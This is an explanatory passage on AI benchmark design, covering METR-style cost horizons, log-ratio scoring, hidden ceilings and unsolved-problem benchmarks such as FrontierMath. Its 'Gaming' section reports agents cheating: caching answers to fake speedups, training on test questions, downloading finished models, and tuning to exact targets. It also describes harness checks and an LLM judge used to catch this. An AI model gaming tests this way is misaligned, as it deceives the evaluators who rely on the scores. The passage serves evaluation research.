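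The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for GPT-5.5 | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR regards the ranking as roughly stable, though the two models swap places in the first row. The same figures show that this measure can jump too. Multiplying the agent's gains by 2.5 at every budget moves the crossing point as much as making human progress 2.5 times as expensive. If human work costs $1,000 per 1 percent, that improvement would raise Opus 4.8's horizon 27-fold, from $120 to $3,300. If an agent became more cost-effective than people at every budget, it would have no horizon, and METR would instead directly compare the returns to spending on agents and on people.

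The method also leaves out people and agents working together, which is the more common arrangement. A person might use an agent for a few cheap improvements and then continue alone, or the two together might achieve something neither would separately. METR would need a controlled experiment to measure these effects.

### Gaming, hidden ceilings and practical value

An agent that exploits a flaw in an uncapped test can gain far more than one extra pass. Suppose it stores the answer during one run and returns it instantly in the next, so the program appears 1,000 times faster. With a reference speedup of 4, the log-ratio score would be almost 5 without the limit. Even with the limit of 3, the agent gets three times the credit of an honest solution that matches the reference. The SWE-fficiency harness therefore rejects programs that reuse stored answers between timing runs or try to detect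 that they are being tested.

Agents have also cheated on PostTrainBench. Some trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training one. A language model checks each run, and flagged runs get the untrained model's score. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents made changes that worked only because they were tuned to the exact accuracy target. The project's maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. But measuring a quantity can sometimes make cheating easier to spot. In Dong and colleagues' rerun, two attempts passed by exploiting the test, and both stood out for their unusual values.

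Even without cheating, an objective with no stated maximum may have a real one. A routing problem has a shortest possible route, and a program needs some time to read its input. If the fastest possible program in the earlier example takes 20 seconds, no honest agent can score above 1.16. The best systems' scores will then cluster, as they do near 100 percent on other benchmarks, but people may not know that the systems have reached a ceiling. For some problems, mathematicians can prove a limit on the best possible answer, which shows how much room for improvement might be left. ALE-Bench probably has some room, since contestants often improve on the winning score after a contest ends.

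A large gain may also matter little in practice. If a function accounts for 1 percent of a program's running time, making it ten times faster shortens the whole run by only 0.9 percent. An agent that trained Gemma to beat Google's version at calling functions optimised for that one skill, while Google had built a general-purpose model. Some gains do carry over. According to METR, the Muon optimiser, a training method that many developers now use, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun. But the maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and considered them less useful for other models. A designer who wants the score to reflect practical value has to choose a quantity that somebody already wants to improve, and separately report the cost of improving it.

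### Unsolved problems

Benchmarks can also avoid a ceiling at the human level by setting tasks that no human has completed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but a program can check any proposed solution. Since nobody knows the solutions, a model can't have memorised them.

Results on unsolved problems are still pass/fail, and it is hard to judge how difficult each problem is. Some may be just beyond what people have managed, and others may be out of reach for decades. If several are about equally hard for AI systems, one new model could solve them all. Once a problem is solved, it becomes less useful as a test, because later models can learn the solution from publications.

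Epoch AI concedes that such problems may not suit a simple accuracy score, but regards each as a valuable case study. A solution would show what a system can do even if the collection never produced a useful trend line. Designers can sometimes get both a case study and a trend line by choosing a problem where the goal is to find the largest or smallest possible value of something. They can then give credit for any improvement on the best known value, even if the best possible value remains unknown. However, many open questions in mathematics are only about whether a statement is true, so there is no such value to measure.
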